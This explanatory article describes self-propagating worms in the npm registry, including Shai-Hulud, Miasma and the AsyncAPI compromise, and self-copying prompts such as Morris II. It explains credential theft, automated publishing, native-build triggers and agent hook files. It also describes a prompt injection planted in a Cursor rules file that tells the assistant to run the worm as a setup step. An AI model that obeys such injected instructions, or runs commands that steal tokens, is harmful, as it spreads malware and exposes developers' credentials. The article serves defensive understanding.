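# Self-propagating worms in package registries and AI applications

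## Registries, publishing rights and self-copying programs

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself. Two recent kinds spread through the tools people use to write software and work with language models. A package worm hides in code that developers download from a public registry. Once it runs on a developer's machine, it steals the developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of the developer's own packages. A self-copying prompt is text that leads a language model to repeat it in output that another model will read. Package worms have spread through public registries, as Shai-Hulud did in September 2025, while self-copying prompts have spread mostly in researchers' test environments. Both kinds are relevant to coding agents, which are language models that run commands on a developer's machine, because these agents read text from strangers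 and may have access to publishing credentials.

### Packages, dependencies and version ranges

A package is a folder of code with a file, `package.json`, that gives its name, its version and the other packages it needs. Developers share packages through a registry, a public store from which developers and build machines download them. PyPI is the registry for Python, and npm is the registry for JavaScript. (npm is also the name of the command-line tool that downloads the packages, and of the company that ran both the tool and the registry until GitHub bought it in 2020.) The npm registry holds more than 3.57 million packages (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*). Publishing there takes an account and one command. The registry does not require the published code to match any public repository (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019, *Small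 World with High Risks*).

A package's dependencies are the other packages it needs. These can have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches them all. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `dom-typer`, which depends on two packages, one of which needs `regenerator-runtime`. Anyone who installs `dom-typer` therefore also gets `regenerator-runtime` without asking for it.

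JavaScript developers favour small packages that each do one thing, so these chains grow long. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025), the average npm project has 30.9 direct dependencies, compared with 4.2 for a PyPI project. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) sampled 10,000 GitHub projects with data to 2023 and found a median of 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies in the finished product, or 23 and 848 including development tools. Each package has its own maintainers, who have the right to publish new versions. Using data to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

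Those new versions reach users through version ranges. A version has three numbers, as in 1.2.0. By the convention npm recommends, the last number rises for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature and the first for a change that breaks existing code. When a developer adds a dependency, the npm tool by default writes a range such as `^1.2.0`, which accepts any release from 1.2.0 up to but excluding 2.0.0. The next fresh install then picks up bug fixes automatically, but it would also pick up a malicious 1.2.1, which is why attackers often pass off their releases as small fixes.

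A lock file slows this down. It records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree so that later installs use the same versions. But a package cannot pass its lock file on to the projects that depend on it, and regenerating the file lets newer versions in. Some developers instead pin their dependencies by specifying an exact version instead of a range, but this fixes only the dependencies they name themselves. In a simulation of a year of npm installs, He and colleagues found that for projects with about 500 or more packages in the tree, pinning gave no protection against malicious updates and could increase exposure to them.

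### One project from install to release

Suppose a developer named Maya maintains a package called `tidy-dates` that formats dates. It has three direct dependencies, and those bring in forty more from about twenty other people.

When Maya runs the install command, npm picks the newest version inside each range and downloads all forty-three packages. Some may need a further step, such as compiling code for her processor. A package can include lifecycle scripts for this, which are commands the installer can run automatically before, during or after installation. npm's *scripts* documentation lists `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, as well as scripts that run when a developer publishes. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare install scripts, but Guo and colleagues note that these run with the user's full privileges, before Maya has used any of the package's code. A malicious script in any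 of the forty-three packages could read her files and send them elsewhere.

Until July 2026, npm ran dependencies' install scripts by default. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 would run them only if the project allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes the procedure: Maya reviews the pending scripts and approves the ones she trusts, and npm saves her choices in `package.json`. By Robert's comparison of release dates, the rival installer pnpm had switched such scripts off eighteen months earlier. Neither change stops a dependency's ordinary code from running when `tidy-dates` or its tests call it, and JavaScript gives that code the same privileges as the rest of the application.

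To release version 1.3.0, Maya has to show the registry that she is allowed to publish `tidy-dates`. She logs in once, and the npm tool saves a publish token, usually in a settings file on her machine called `.npmrc`. The token is a secret that lets its holder release new versions. The registry accepts it whether Maya or a thief sends it.

Many projects leave releases to CI (continuous integration), machines that automatically build, test and release a project's code. When Maya marks a new version in her repository, a CI machine fetches the code, installs the forty-three packages, runs the tests and publishes. Nobody is there to confirm the release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so a CI job that uses a stored token needs one that skips this check. Until the end of July 2026, a thief with such a token could also create more tokens and add a maintainer. GitHub then began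 requiring a second factor for those two actions (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). The token can still publish directly, but GitHub plans to end this around January 2027. GitHub's preferred replacement is trusted publishing, in which CI presents a short-lived identity token instead of a stored secret.

Code from twenty strangers runs on both Maya's laptop and the CI machine, and both hold the credential that publishes `tidy-dates`. If any of that code steals the credential and uses it to publish an infected version 1.3.1, every project whose version range accepts 1.3.1 can install it.

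### Trojans, worms and injected instructions

A trojan is a malicious program disguised as a useful one, and a person has to place each copy. A malicious package whose name is one letter away from a popular package's name is a trojan. It may steal from everyone who installs it, but the attacker has to repeat the work to infect a second package. A worm infects the next package itself. Developers still play a part in a package worm's spread, since they start installs and write the CI jobs that start others, but none of them decides to publish the next infected package.

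A language model can now do much of what Maya does. A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase and runs commands or edits files to complete a task. It receives both the user's request and the contents of the files as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is text that a model reads while working and treats as an instruction from its user or operator. If Maya asks an agent to summarise a package's documentation, for example, the documentation might include an instruction for AI readers to end with a pancake recipe. The injection has worked if the agent adds the recipe to its summary.

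Suppose the sentence also includes an instruction to copy it into the summary, and a colleague's agent later reads that summary. That agent may then follow the same instructions. An injected instruction that copies itself this way is a self-copying prompt. Researchers built one, Morris II, in a test environment. Each successful transmission from an infected application, agent or maintainer to the next is a hop.

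### The reproduction number and the generation interval

The reproduction number, R, is a measure from epidemiology that also describes how worms spread. It is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. If R is 3, one infected maintainer leads to 3 more, then 9, 27 and 81, so after four hops the worm has infected 121 people. If R is 0.5, a hundred infected maintainers lead to 50 more, then 25, and the outbreak ends at about 200 infections. *Infectious Disease Modeling*, a 2025 review, explains that an infection can grow into an epidemic if R is above 1 and tends to die out if R is below 1.

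R has no clock in it. The generation interval supplies one: it is the time from the moment an infector caught the infection to the moment the infector passed it on, in the definition that *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* uses. If every interval has the same length T, and new infections grow at the rate r, then

R = e^(rT), and the doubling time is ln 2 / r = T × ln 2 / ln R.

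The formulas come from *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, which applies them to two mosquito-borne viruses. With R at 3, new infections double about every 30 hours if the interval is two days, and every 76 minutes if it is two hours. The shorter interval leaves defenders far less time to notice.

R is also not a fixed property of a worm. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about diseases, whose R depends on behaviour and surroundings as well as on the germ. In the simplest models, R equals the rate at which a case infects others multiplied by the time the case stays infectious. If an infected release captures a new maintainer every half hour and the registry removes each such release after two hours, R is 4. If removal takes twenty minutes, R falls to about 0.67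 and the outbreak shrinks. This calculation somewhat underestimates R, because a thief can keep using a stolen token after the registry removes the release that stole it.

R is an average, and individual cases vary widely. Most people who install an infected package may infect nobody because they publish nothing, while Zimmermann and colleagues found individual maintainers whose packages reached hundreds of thousands of other packages. A worm that compromises one maintainer with fifty packages can infect all fifty in a single hop, so counting infected packages does not give R.

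### The 2016 warning and the 2018 token theft

Sam Saccone told npm in January 2016 that a worm could spread through its registry. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes software vulnerabilities, made the warning public on 26 March in *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016). The note attributes the risk to a combination of three features: version ranges accept new releases by default, users stay logged in until they log out, and most of the community installs from one central registry. In Saccone's example, a maintainer installs an infected package, whose lifecycle script publishes a new package containing the worm. The script then adds that package as a dependency to everything the maintainer can publish, and releases each as a bug fix so that other projects' version ranges will accept it.

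npm replied that the feature worked as intended. Its statement in the note argued that any measure short of disabling lifecycle scripts would mean predicting what an arbitrary script will do, a task it compared to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. In npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, a post on its blog, the company judged the scripts more useful than the worm was dangerous. It planned to rely on speed instead: it monitored how often people published, and could halt all publishing while it removed infected packages. The CERT Coordination Center knew of no practical solution and suggested that maintainers log out, lock their versions and switch scripts off.

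npm's argument is a fair one against trying to tell good scripts from bad. It has no bearing on the standing login, which Saccone's worm needed just as much. A script alone cannot complete a release that requires a code from the maintainer's phone, and npm's post mentioned that a second factor for the public registry was in the works but unfinished.

Two years later an attacker stole those logins through ESLint, a widely used tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. One of its maintainers had reused a password on several sites and had no second factor on npm. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), the attacker presumably found the password in another site's breach, then created a token in the maintainer's account and published a malicious version of `eslint-config-eslint` at 9:49 UTC. Its post-install script sent the attacker the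 contents of the victim's `.npmrc` file, including publish tokens. The attacker withdrew that version after 36 minutes and at 10:40 put the same script into `eslint-scope`, a more popular package. A user reported the problem at 11:17, and npm removed the release at 12:37. The exposure window, the time from a malicious version's publication to its removal, was just under two hours.

npm then revoked every token on the registry created before a cutoff that afternoon, 12:30 UTC by ESLint's account and 14:30 by npm's *Incident report* (2018), and every registered user had to log in again. The company estimated that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, but found no evidence that the attacker had obtained or used any. A programming mistake had helped. The script assumed that `.npmrc` held a single line, and npm's *Community questions following the eslint security incident*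 explains that its request failed whenever the file held more. The same post warned that if npm took install scripts away, attackers would move their code into the packages themselves.

The `eslint-scope` release stole credentials but did not spread by itself, because its script did not publish anything. The attacker would have had to use each stolen token by hand, and the mass revocation of tokens prevented that. In September 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* described Shai-Hulud, a worm that combined credential theft with automatic publishing and had by then affected more than 500 packages.

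## How a package worm copies itself

Shai-Hulud automated the work that the `eslint-scope` attacker would have had to do by hand. Attackers released the worm on the public npm registry in September 2025 and a revised version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, in November. The worm is named after the sandworms in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and it used the name for the GitHub repositories where it put stolen secrets.

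### The disputed starting point

The earliest infected release that the security company ReversingLabs found was version 0.0.3 of `rxnt-authentication`, which appeared on 14 September 2025 at 17:58:50 UTC. *Updated and Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Targets CrowdStrike npm Packages* (Pandya, van der Zee and Brown, 2025) lists six more packages from the same minute, so a script was probably already using someone's account.

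Securelist's *Massive npm infection*, from the security company Kaspersky, argues that another package, `ngx-bootstrap` 18.1.4, was the first one infected. The worm makes the same changes to every package it infects, including adding a command that runs after installation. In `ngx-bootstrap`, that command ran before installation, and an archive inside the package had a different name from the one in later infections, so someone probably prepared this package by hand.

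That does not prove `ngx-bootstrap` came first. Pandya and colleagues found seven versions of the worm's code, and the worm cannot edit itself, so the attacker must have released each version separately. `ngx-bootstrap` could have been the starting point for any of them. The `rxnt-authentication` release names its script `postInstall`, but the name npm documents is `postinstall`. If npm ignored the misspelt name, that release could not have infected people who only installed it, however early it appeared.

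How the attacker got the first publish token is also unclear, and the evidence for both suggested routes is circumstantial. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, suggests phishing emails that imitated npm and asked developers to update their login settings. Trend Micro treats phishing as the established cause, but its account conflates Shai-Hulud with an attack that diverted cryptocurrency payments. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site on computer crime, describes that attack as a separate campaign a few days earlier. The token may instead have come from the "s1ngularity" theft of August 2025, in which attackers infected the Nx build tool. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* notes that both attacks put stolen data in victims' own GitHub accounts and targeted Linux and macOS users.

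### Installation and the search for secrets

Suppose Maya, who maintains `tidy-dates`, has 25 packages on npm in September 2025, and one of them depends on a package that has just released an infected version. Her next install downloads that version. It includes a `postinstall` script, which npm at the time ran without asking, and the script starts a file called `bundle.js` as soon as the package is installed. According to Securelist, the file is over 3 MB and contains the whole worm, along with ordinary libraries for working with GitHub and with Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

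The worm identifies the operating system and looks for an npm token and a GitHub token. On Windows it does almost nothing except scan for secrets, and on any system it stops if it has no valid GitHub token. Maya uses a Mac and has logged in to both services, so the worm continues.

The worm then collects any other credentials it can reach. It reads environment variables, which are named settings that a computer passes to the programs it runs. CI jobs often keep their tokens there. On a cloud machine, the worm also tries the metadata service, an internal address that gives temporary credentials to programs on that machine. To search Maya's files, it downloads TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding exposed secrets that recognises more than 800 kinds, according to ReversingLabs.

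If the worm has a token that can create repositories in Maya's GitHub account, it creates a public one called "Shai-Hulud" and uploads a file containing the secrets it found. The file is in Base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse. The attacker can collect it without running a server, but so can anyone else who searches GitHub for the repository's name.

If a script finds that the GitHub token can create branches and CI workflows, the worm adds its own workflow to the repositories Maya can reach. Each later push of code can then send the repository's CI secrets to an address on webhook.site, a public service for receiving web requests. Those secrets may include publish tokens that were never on Maya's laptop, and Pandya and colleagues note that the workflow stays in place after the laptop is clean. The worm also copied organisations' private repositories into public ones, which exposed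 their source code but did not help infect npm packages.

### Publishing the infected versions

To publish as Maya, the worm first sends her npm token to the registry, which returns her username if the token is valid. The worm then searches for packages under that username and picks the 20 with the most downloads. The first three versions of the worm picked only 10, and Pandya and colleagues found that the attacker changed only this number in the fourth version.

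For each of the 20 packages, the worm downloads the current release, unpacks it, adds `bundle.js` and the `postinstall` command, raises the version number by one and publishes the result. `tidy-dates` 1.3.0 becomes 1.3.1, which every project with the range `^1.3.0` accepts. The package's own code is still there, so it can still format dates. The change may not appear in Maya's source repository, because the worm works from the published package. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) lists such differences between source code and published packages as one place where malicious code can escape review.

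After a single hop, the worm has infected 20 of Maya's packages, all but her five least popular. An hour later Omar, who maintains a calendar library, runs an install that brings in `tidy-dates` 1.3.1. The worm steals his token and uses it to infect his packages too. If Omar had published no packages, his secrets would still be on GitHub, but the worm could not have spread any further through him.

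The worm could also infect the same package repeatedly. Pandya and colleagues list 17 malicious versions of a single package, `@operato/board`. According to Securelist, such cases arose because the worm reached several of a package's maintainers and published from each account in turn. If Omar could also publish `tidy-dates`, his machine could publish another infected version even after Maya removed version 1.3.1 and replaced her token.

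Without an npm token, the worm cannot publish anything, though it can still upload the victim's other secrets. A read-only token passes the username check but fails when the worm tries to publish. With a token that covers only `tidy-dates`, the worm can infect only that package, even though the search by username returns all of Maya's packages.

Requiring a second factor stops the worm at the same point, unless the stolen token lets CI jobs skip this check. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that registries should require a person's explicit consent for every release, using a second factor that resists phishing. Such a rule would end fully automatic releases, which many projects rely on.

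### What Shai-Hulud 2.0 changed

The revised worm appeared on 24 November 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. How the worm got in is better documented this time. A day after the outbreak began, Makari's *Shai Hulud Attacks Persist Through GitHub Actions Vulnerabilities* traced it to badly configured CI workflows at two open-source projects, AsyncAPI and PostHog. PostHog's workflow would run code that any stranger proposed. Some analysts, including Hicks (2025) in *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, had at first assumed phishing again.

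npm had announced that it would revoke an older type of publish token on 9 December, and Eriksen, in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, thinks the attacker wanted to use such tokens before then.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the worm starts | After the package installs | Before the package installs |
| Operating systems | Mainly Linux and macOS | Windows as well |
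| Packages infected per victim | Up to 20 | Up to 100 |
| If the victim has no usable GitHub token | The worm stops | The worm tries other victims' tokens |
| If it finds no usable GitHub or npm token anywhere | The worm stops | The worm tries to wipe the home directory |
| Remote control of infected machines | None | Through GitHub |

The worm now started from a `preinstall` script, which runs even if the installation then fails, according to the security company Zscaler. The attacker therefore gained the installs that fail partway. Unit 42 says the change also removed the need for human interaction and guaranteed that the worm ran on virtually every build server. That seems too strong, because the September script also needed no human action beyond the install, and an installer that ignores lifecycle scripts would ignore both the September script and the new one.

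The attacker also made the worm harder to notice. A small loader posed as an installer for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used Bun to run the main file. Datadog Security Labs thinks this was meant to avoid security tools that watch Node.js, the program developers normally use. On a developer's laptop, the main file ran as a separate background process, so the install finished normally while the theft continued. In CI, it ran as part of the install, probably because many CI machines shut down when the job ends. TrendAI found that the loader could also locate Bun on Windows, so Windows no longer offered the protection it had in September.

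The higher limit on packages lets the worm infect all 25 of Maya's packages but makes no difference to a maintainer with three, so it raises the number of infected packages per hop more than it raises R. However, CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* reports that the security firm Aikido found errors in the attack's code that limited its spread.

### Borrowed tokens and the conditional wipe

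The September worm could not continue if a victim had an npm token but no GitHub token. The November worm gave every repository of stolen data the same description, "Sha1-Hulud: The Second Coming.", so in that case it could search GitHub for the phrase to find tokens it had stolen from other people.

Suppose Omar has an npm token but no GitHub token. The worm finds the repository it created in Maya's account, takes her GitHub token from the file there and checks that the token still works. It then creates another repository under her name and puts Omar's secrets in it. If it finds no working token on GitHub, it skips the upload and starts publishing with Omar's npm token.

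Omar could now search his own GitHub account, find nothing and wrongly conclude that he was safe. Datadog Security Labs warns victims about this mistake, and for the same reason treats its count of affected GitHub users as a minimum. If Maya leaves a token active, it helps the worm steal from strangers.

The wipe comes at the end of this search. Some reports, Hicks's among them, describe it as what happens if the worm cannot log in to GitHub or cannot find tokens. The code that Datadog Security Labs published shows narrower conditions. The worm tries to delete the home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files, only when all of these things are true:

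- it has no GitHub token from this machine that it can use to store the stolen data;
- it cannot find a working token from another victim;
- it has no npm token to publish with.

According to Unit 42, the worm overwrites files before deleting them, which makes them hard to recover. It targets only files that the user owns and can change, so the rest of the system should remain intact.

Under these conditions, the worm wipes machines that are of no use to the attacker. A professional maintainer with several active logins would lose credentials but keep the files, while a student trying out a JavaScript tutorial on a laptop with no GitHub or npm login could lose everything in the home directory. As long as other victims' tokens are exposed in public repositories, the worm can usually use one of them instead of wiping the machine. Defenders who remove those repositories and revoke the tokens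 protect the tokens' owners, but they make a wipe more likely on the next machine that has no credentials of its own.

### Two companies in the November wave

Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* describes how the worm went through its whole cycle at the software company Postman on 24 November. At 05:00 UTC an automatic build started for a project with no proper lock file, so the build fetched the newest versions of its dependencies, including infected AsyncAPI packages. The CI job also had access to an npm token that could publish many of Postman's own packages. Over the next fifteen minutes the worm used the token to publish three infected versions of each of 17 packages, a total of 51 releases. No one at Postman made a decision at any point in this process. Staff noticed the strange releases about three hours later and revoked the token at 08:32.

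The token also had rights to other Postman packages, but the worm infected only the 17 without the npm setting that requires a second factor for each release and refuses tokens. The comparison is unusually well controlled, since the worm, the token and the CI job were the same for both groups, and it supports Weaver's argument about human consent.

An AsyncAPI package also reached Zapier, which makes tools for connecting web services, through an indirect dependency. Zapier's own packages became infected as well.

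At Trigger.dev, another software company, the worm ran but could not copy itself. An engineer ran an install at about 20:27 UTC on 24 November, and an infected package in the dependency tree started the worm. This was more than two hours after the last infected release that Datadog Security Labs observed, so people were evidently still installing older infected releases. The engineer's laptop had no npm token, and the company required a second factor for publishing anyway, so none of its packages became infected.

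The worm stole the engineer's GitHub credentials. About two hours later, someone began using them to copy Trigger.dev's repositories, 669 times in all, while the engineer slept and then went back to work. The next afternoon the intruder overwrote 199 branches in ten minutes, before a colleague noticed the many Slack notifications and the company cut off the account. Trigger.dev found no other victim with this kind of damage and suspects a person did it by hand after the worm had finished. Trigger.dev's publishing rules stopped the worm from spreading but could not protect the other credentials on the laptop.

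### Spreading without a command server

Shai-Hulud spread without relying on a server controlled by its operator. Many other malicious programs contact such a server for instructions or more code, so defenders can disable every copy at once by seizing the server or blocking its address. Datadog Security Labs explains that the November worm makes its next copy by reading its own file. The worm uses the victim's publish token, npm distributes the new release, and GitHub stores the stolen data.

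The September worm used one fixed address, on webhook.site, to receive secrets from the CI workflows it planted. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised companies to block that site in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). By 16 September the address had apparently stopped working because it had received too much traffic. The attacker lost some stolen data as a result, but the worm could still publish, and Charlie Eriksen of Aikido told Krebs on Security that infected versions were still appearing that day. In November the worm sent its stolen data to GitHub instead, which a software company can hardly block without stopping its own work.

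Shai-Hulud 2.0 let the attacker control infected machines remotely, though it did not need this to spread. It registered the machines with GitHub as self-hosted runners, which are computers that accept CI jobs, and added a workflow through which the attacker could send them commands. A day later, Datadog Security Labs believed that nobody had used this remote control.

Because the worm did not use a server, the attacker could not repair or recall copies that were already out. Each improved version in September had to start its own outbreak while the older versions kept spreading. On 16 September, Pandya and colleagues saw two earlier versions reappear in new packages, most likely because these copies had reached new accounts. The worm also needed new tokens to keep spreading. Once it had used up those it could reach, it would stall until somebody else installed an infected package.

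Defenders could still stop new copies centrally, because each one had to pass through the npm registry. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 infected packages in September and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. The block kept recognisable copies from publishing, wherever they were running. It did not recover the stolen credentials, and GitHub later warned that an attacker who saves some tokens can start again weeks or months afterwards.

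A new attacker needs very little to start, because there is no server to set up. The worm's source code became public on 12 May 2026, and Unit 42 reported that other attackers had already started to copy it.

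## What makes the malicious code run

An infected package does no harm until a program runs the worm's code. Shai-Hulud ran its code through install scripts. In 2026 attackers also used native builds, ordinary imports, and the settings files of editors and coding agents. The trigger determines whose machines a worm can reach and which safeguards can stop it.

### Install scripts and native builds

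An install script starts the worm when a developer or a CI job installs a project that has the infected package anywhere in its dependency tree.

Many security tools therefore look for install scripts in `package.json`. On 3 June 2026 an attacker got around them with Miasma, a worm in the Shai-Hulud family. The infected packages had no install script, but they had a file called `binding.gyp`, which normally tells the program node-gyp how to compile the parts of a package written in C or C++. As Aikido explains, npm started node-gyp whenever a package contained this file, even if `package.json` listed no scripts. The file format allows a shell command where the names of source files usually go. Miasma's `binding.gyp` was 157 bytes long, and its command started the worm.

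In *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack*, Likhith (2026) counted 57 infected packages and at least 286 malicious versions, all published in under two hours. Some packages had a malicious release for almost every major version. `awaitly-postgres` had 24, one for each major version from 0 to 23, so even a project that accepted only version 5 could have installed the worm.

Running an install was still enough to trigger the worm, but a scanner that checked only the scripts in `package.json` would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who opened one of the packages, `executable-stories-demo`, would have seen a 4.5 MB file next to the real entry file of 27 KB. When Likhith installed an infected release on a CI machine, the worm's code started within four seconds and was uploading stolen credentials after about thirteen, which left no time to notice the build and cancel it.

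The worm also carried a version of this trick for RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Robert lists RubyGems as still open to code that runs during native builds.

### The @asyncapi compromise

An attacker can also put malicious code in the files that a program loads when it imports a package. This code runs when someone starts an application, test or build that imports the package, not when the package is merely installed.

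This happened on 14 July 2026 to AsyncAPI, an open-source project that Shai-Hulud 2.0 had already entered through its CI the previous November. The attack exploited the same kind of weakness, a workflow that ran code proposed by strangers and gave it access to the project's credentials. According to Microsoft, someone had tested the weakness in April, and a proposed fix had been under review since 17 May.

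At 05:08 UTC the attacker submitted a malicious change amid a flood of spam. AsyncAPI says the workflow ran the change eight minutes later and leaked the credentials of the project's bot account. According to Microsoft, the public records show that the workflow processed the change before someone began pushing code as the bot, but not how the attacker obtained the credentials.

The maintainers found the malicious change at 06:09, but the bot kept its access until 08:40. During that time, the attacker used the bot to add malware to two repositories, and the project's own release workflows published it in five versions of four packages. Three versions appeared at about 07:10 and the others at 08:06 and 08:30. npm had removed all five by 11:18, so the first three were available for just over four hours and the last for just under three. The maintainers would probably have prevented all five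 releases if they had revoked the bot's access as soon as they found the change. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) puts the four packages' combined downloads at more than 3 million a week.

When a program imported one of these packages, the malicious code started a background process that kept running after the program had stopped. This process downloaded a larger program from IPFS, a peer-to-peer file-sharing network, and ran it. None of the packages had an install script, so telling npm to ignore scripts gave no protection.

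In 2018 npm predicted that attackers would move their code into the packages themselves if it removed install scripts. The compromise came six days after npm 12 disabled those scripts by default, but the timing does not prove a connection. Microsoft thinks the attacker left out install scripts to avoid scanners, which would have been reason enough before npm 12 too.

A package deep in the dependency tree may never load, in which case this trigger doesn't fire. But the trigger can reach servers that run a finished application and never install anything. Those servers rarely hold publish tokens, so they are more useful for theft than for spreading a worm. CI machines are useful for both, because Maya's tests import many of her dependencies on the same machine that publishes `tidy-dates`.

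The malware released that day was not actively spreading. Microsoft found that the modules for stealing credentials and infecting other packages were switched off, while remote control of infected machines was on. Datadog Security Labs wrote on the day of the attack that the code did steal credentials, but Microsoft's account seems more reliable because it is based on settings recovered from the malware. The difference matters little to a victim, since the operator could have switched the modules on later. Microsoft calls the malware Miasma, but AsyncAPI says the malware uses that name and has little to do with the Miasma worm.

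### Files that run when a project opens

A worm can also reach developers who do not install anything. Two common tools read files from a project's repository and run the commands in them:

- Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, reads `.vscode/tasks.json`. This file lists routine commands, such as building the project, and can mark a command to run as soon as someone opens the folder.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads `.claude/settings.json`. This file can define hooks, which are shell commands that the tool runs at set moments, such as the start of a session.

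Both features have ordinary uses. For example, a team might use a hook to set up everyone's environment the same way. But the files are copied with the repository, so anyone who can change the repository can choose commands that run on other people's machines. Check Point Research demonstrated this with a hook that opened the calculator when Claude Code started.

Worms have since used both files in real attacks. Suppose Maya and Omar work on the same repository and a worm steals Maya's GitHub token. The worm uses the token to add the two files and a copy of itself to the repository. Omar then downloads the latest changes and starts Claude Code, which runs the hook for the start of a session. The worm is now on Omar's machine, although he has not installed a package or asked the agent to do anything.

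The hook is an ordinary command, and the program that surrounds the language model runs it without involving the model. Even a model that could refuse every prompt injection would therefore not have protected Omar. Datadog Security Labs warns that a project's code may run as soon as the developer trusts the project, before the first prompt.

The same worms also plant a file containing a prompt injection, which works only if the model follows it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, gives its assistant any standing instructions in a project's rules file. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* describes an attack in which this file tells the assistant to run the worm as a setup step.

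Pillar Security lists the six files in one malicious commit (a saved set of changes) from a real attack. One file held the malware, and the other five were included only to start it. Four of those five were for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. The fifth was `package.json`, where the attacker had replaced the test command so that running the project's tests would also start the malware. Forkast reports a similar commit to the `Azure/durabletask` repository in June 2026. The attacker had dated it to 2020 and marked it so that CI would skip it.

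Visual Studio Code limits what the contents of an unfamiliar folder can do until the user confirms that they trust it. This safeguard helps against a stranger's malicious repository, but much less against a worm, which adds its files to projects that the victim's colleagues already trust.

A newer default may help more. In February, Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to change how automatic tasks work in version 1.109. According to VPNCentral's *North Korean hackers abuse VS Code auto-run tasks to push StoatWaffle malware*, that version turned them off by default. If so, opening an infected folder in an up-to-date editor no longer starts the worm unless the user has turned automatic tasks back on. Other editors built on the same code may behave differently. Oasis Security found that Cursor, by default, did not ask users whether they trusted a folder, so a project's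 tasks could run as soon as the folder opened.

A worm already on a machine can also look for other projects to infect. Tenable says Miasma and a related worm search the developer's whole home directory for the settings files of AI coding tools.

### What npm 12 changed

npm released version 12 on 8 July 2026 with three new defaults. The first, the block on dependencies' unapproved install scripts, also covers builds that start only because a package contains `binding.gyp`. Miasma's trick from June therefore no longer works by default. A project's own install scripts still run.

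The other two defaults make npm 12 refuse dependencies hosted outside the registry, in Git repositories or at other web addresses, unless the user allows them. GitHub explains that Git dependencies had left a way around script blocking. A Git dependency could include an npm settings file that replaced the Git program with another program, which npm would then run even if the user had set it to ignore scripts. Dependencies from local files and folders work as before.

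pnpm, which had blocked dependencies' scripts since January 2025, added a 24-hour cooldown in version 11 on 28 April 2026. This means that it refuses any package version less than a day old. npm has had a similar setting since February 2026, but Robert points out that it is off by default. A cooldown works whatever the trigger is. npm removed the infected @asyncapi releases within about four hours, so a 24-hour cooldown would have kept out all five. The drawback is that it delays urgent security fixes by a day as well.

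| Trigger | What has to happen | Do npm 12's defaults stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Install script | Someone installs a project that depends on the package | Yes, unless the project has approved the package's scripts |
| Native build | The same | Yes, with the same exception |
| Import | A program, test or build loads the package | No |
| Editor task | Someone opens the project in an editor that allows automatic tasks | No |
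| Agent hook | Someone starts a coding agent in a project they trust | No |

Many projects depend on install scripts, so the exception for approved scripts is important. Packages such as `sharp` and `bcrypt` need a native build, and tools such as Cypress and Playwright download programs during installation. If the project has not approved a script, npm 12 skips it with a warning and the install still succeeds. A program that needs a missing native module then fails when it tries to load it. Teams can choose a stricter setting that stops the install instead (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*).

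Developers also have little information when they approve a script. npm shows them the command but not what it will do, such as which files it will read or whether it will contact a server. Gooding writes that a compromised release can no longer run on its own, but she limits this to packages that the project has not already approved. If an attacker takes over a package that needs a native build, many projects may therefore have already approved its scripts.

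### Why install scripts still worked in August

About four weeks after npm 12 came out, the ChainDrop worm spread through more than 400 packages. It still typically started from a `preinstall` script, probably because many developers and CI machines were using older versions of npm. Indirect evidence supports this explanation, but it remains an inference because there appear to be no published figures for how many installs used npm 12 that summer.

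Most people get npm as part of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and they often keep the version that came with it. Node.js 26.4.0 included npm 11.17.0, which can warn about install scripts but still runs them. When npm 12 came out, its developers were still hoping to include it in Node.js 24 and 26. Until then, users of those Node.js versions had to upgrade to npm 12 themselves.

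Some users could not upgrade npm without also upgrading Node.js. According to npm's changelog, version 12 needs Node.js 22.22.2, 24.15 or 26, or a later release in those lines, which rules out Node.js 20. NodeSource (2026) reports 103.7 million downloads of Node.js 20 in July, compared with 283.9 million for Node.js 22 and 358.8 million for Node.js 24. Node.js 20 therefore made up about one in seven downloads of the three versions, though downloads don't measure how many machines use each version. Linux distributions can be further behind. Debian's *npm* page still lists version 9.2.0 for the stable release.

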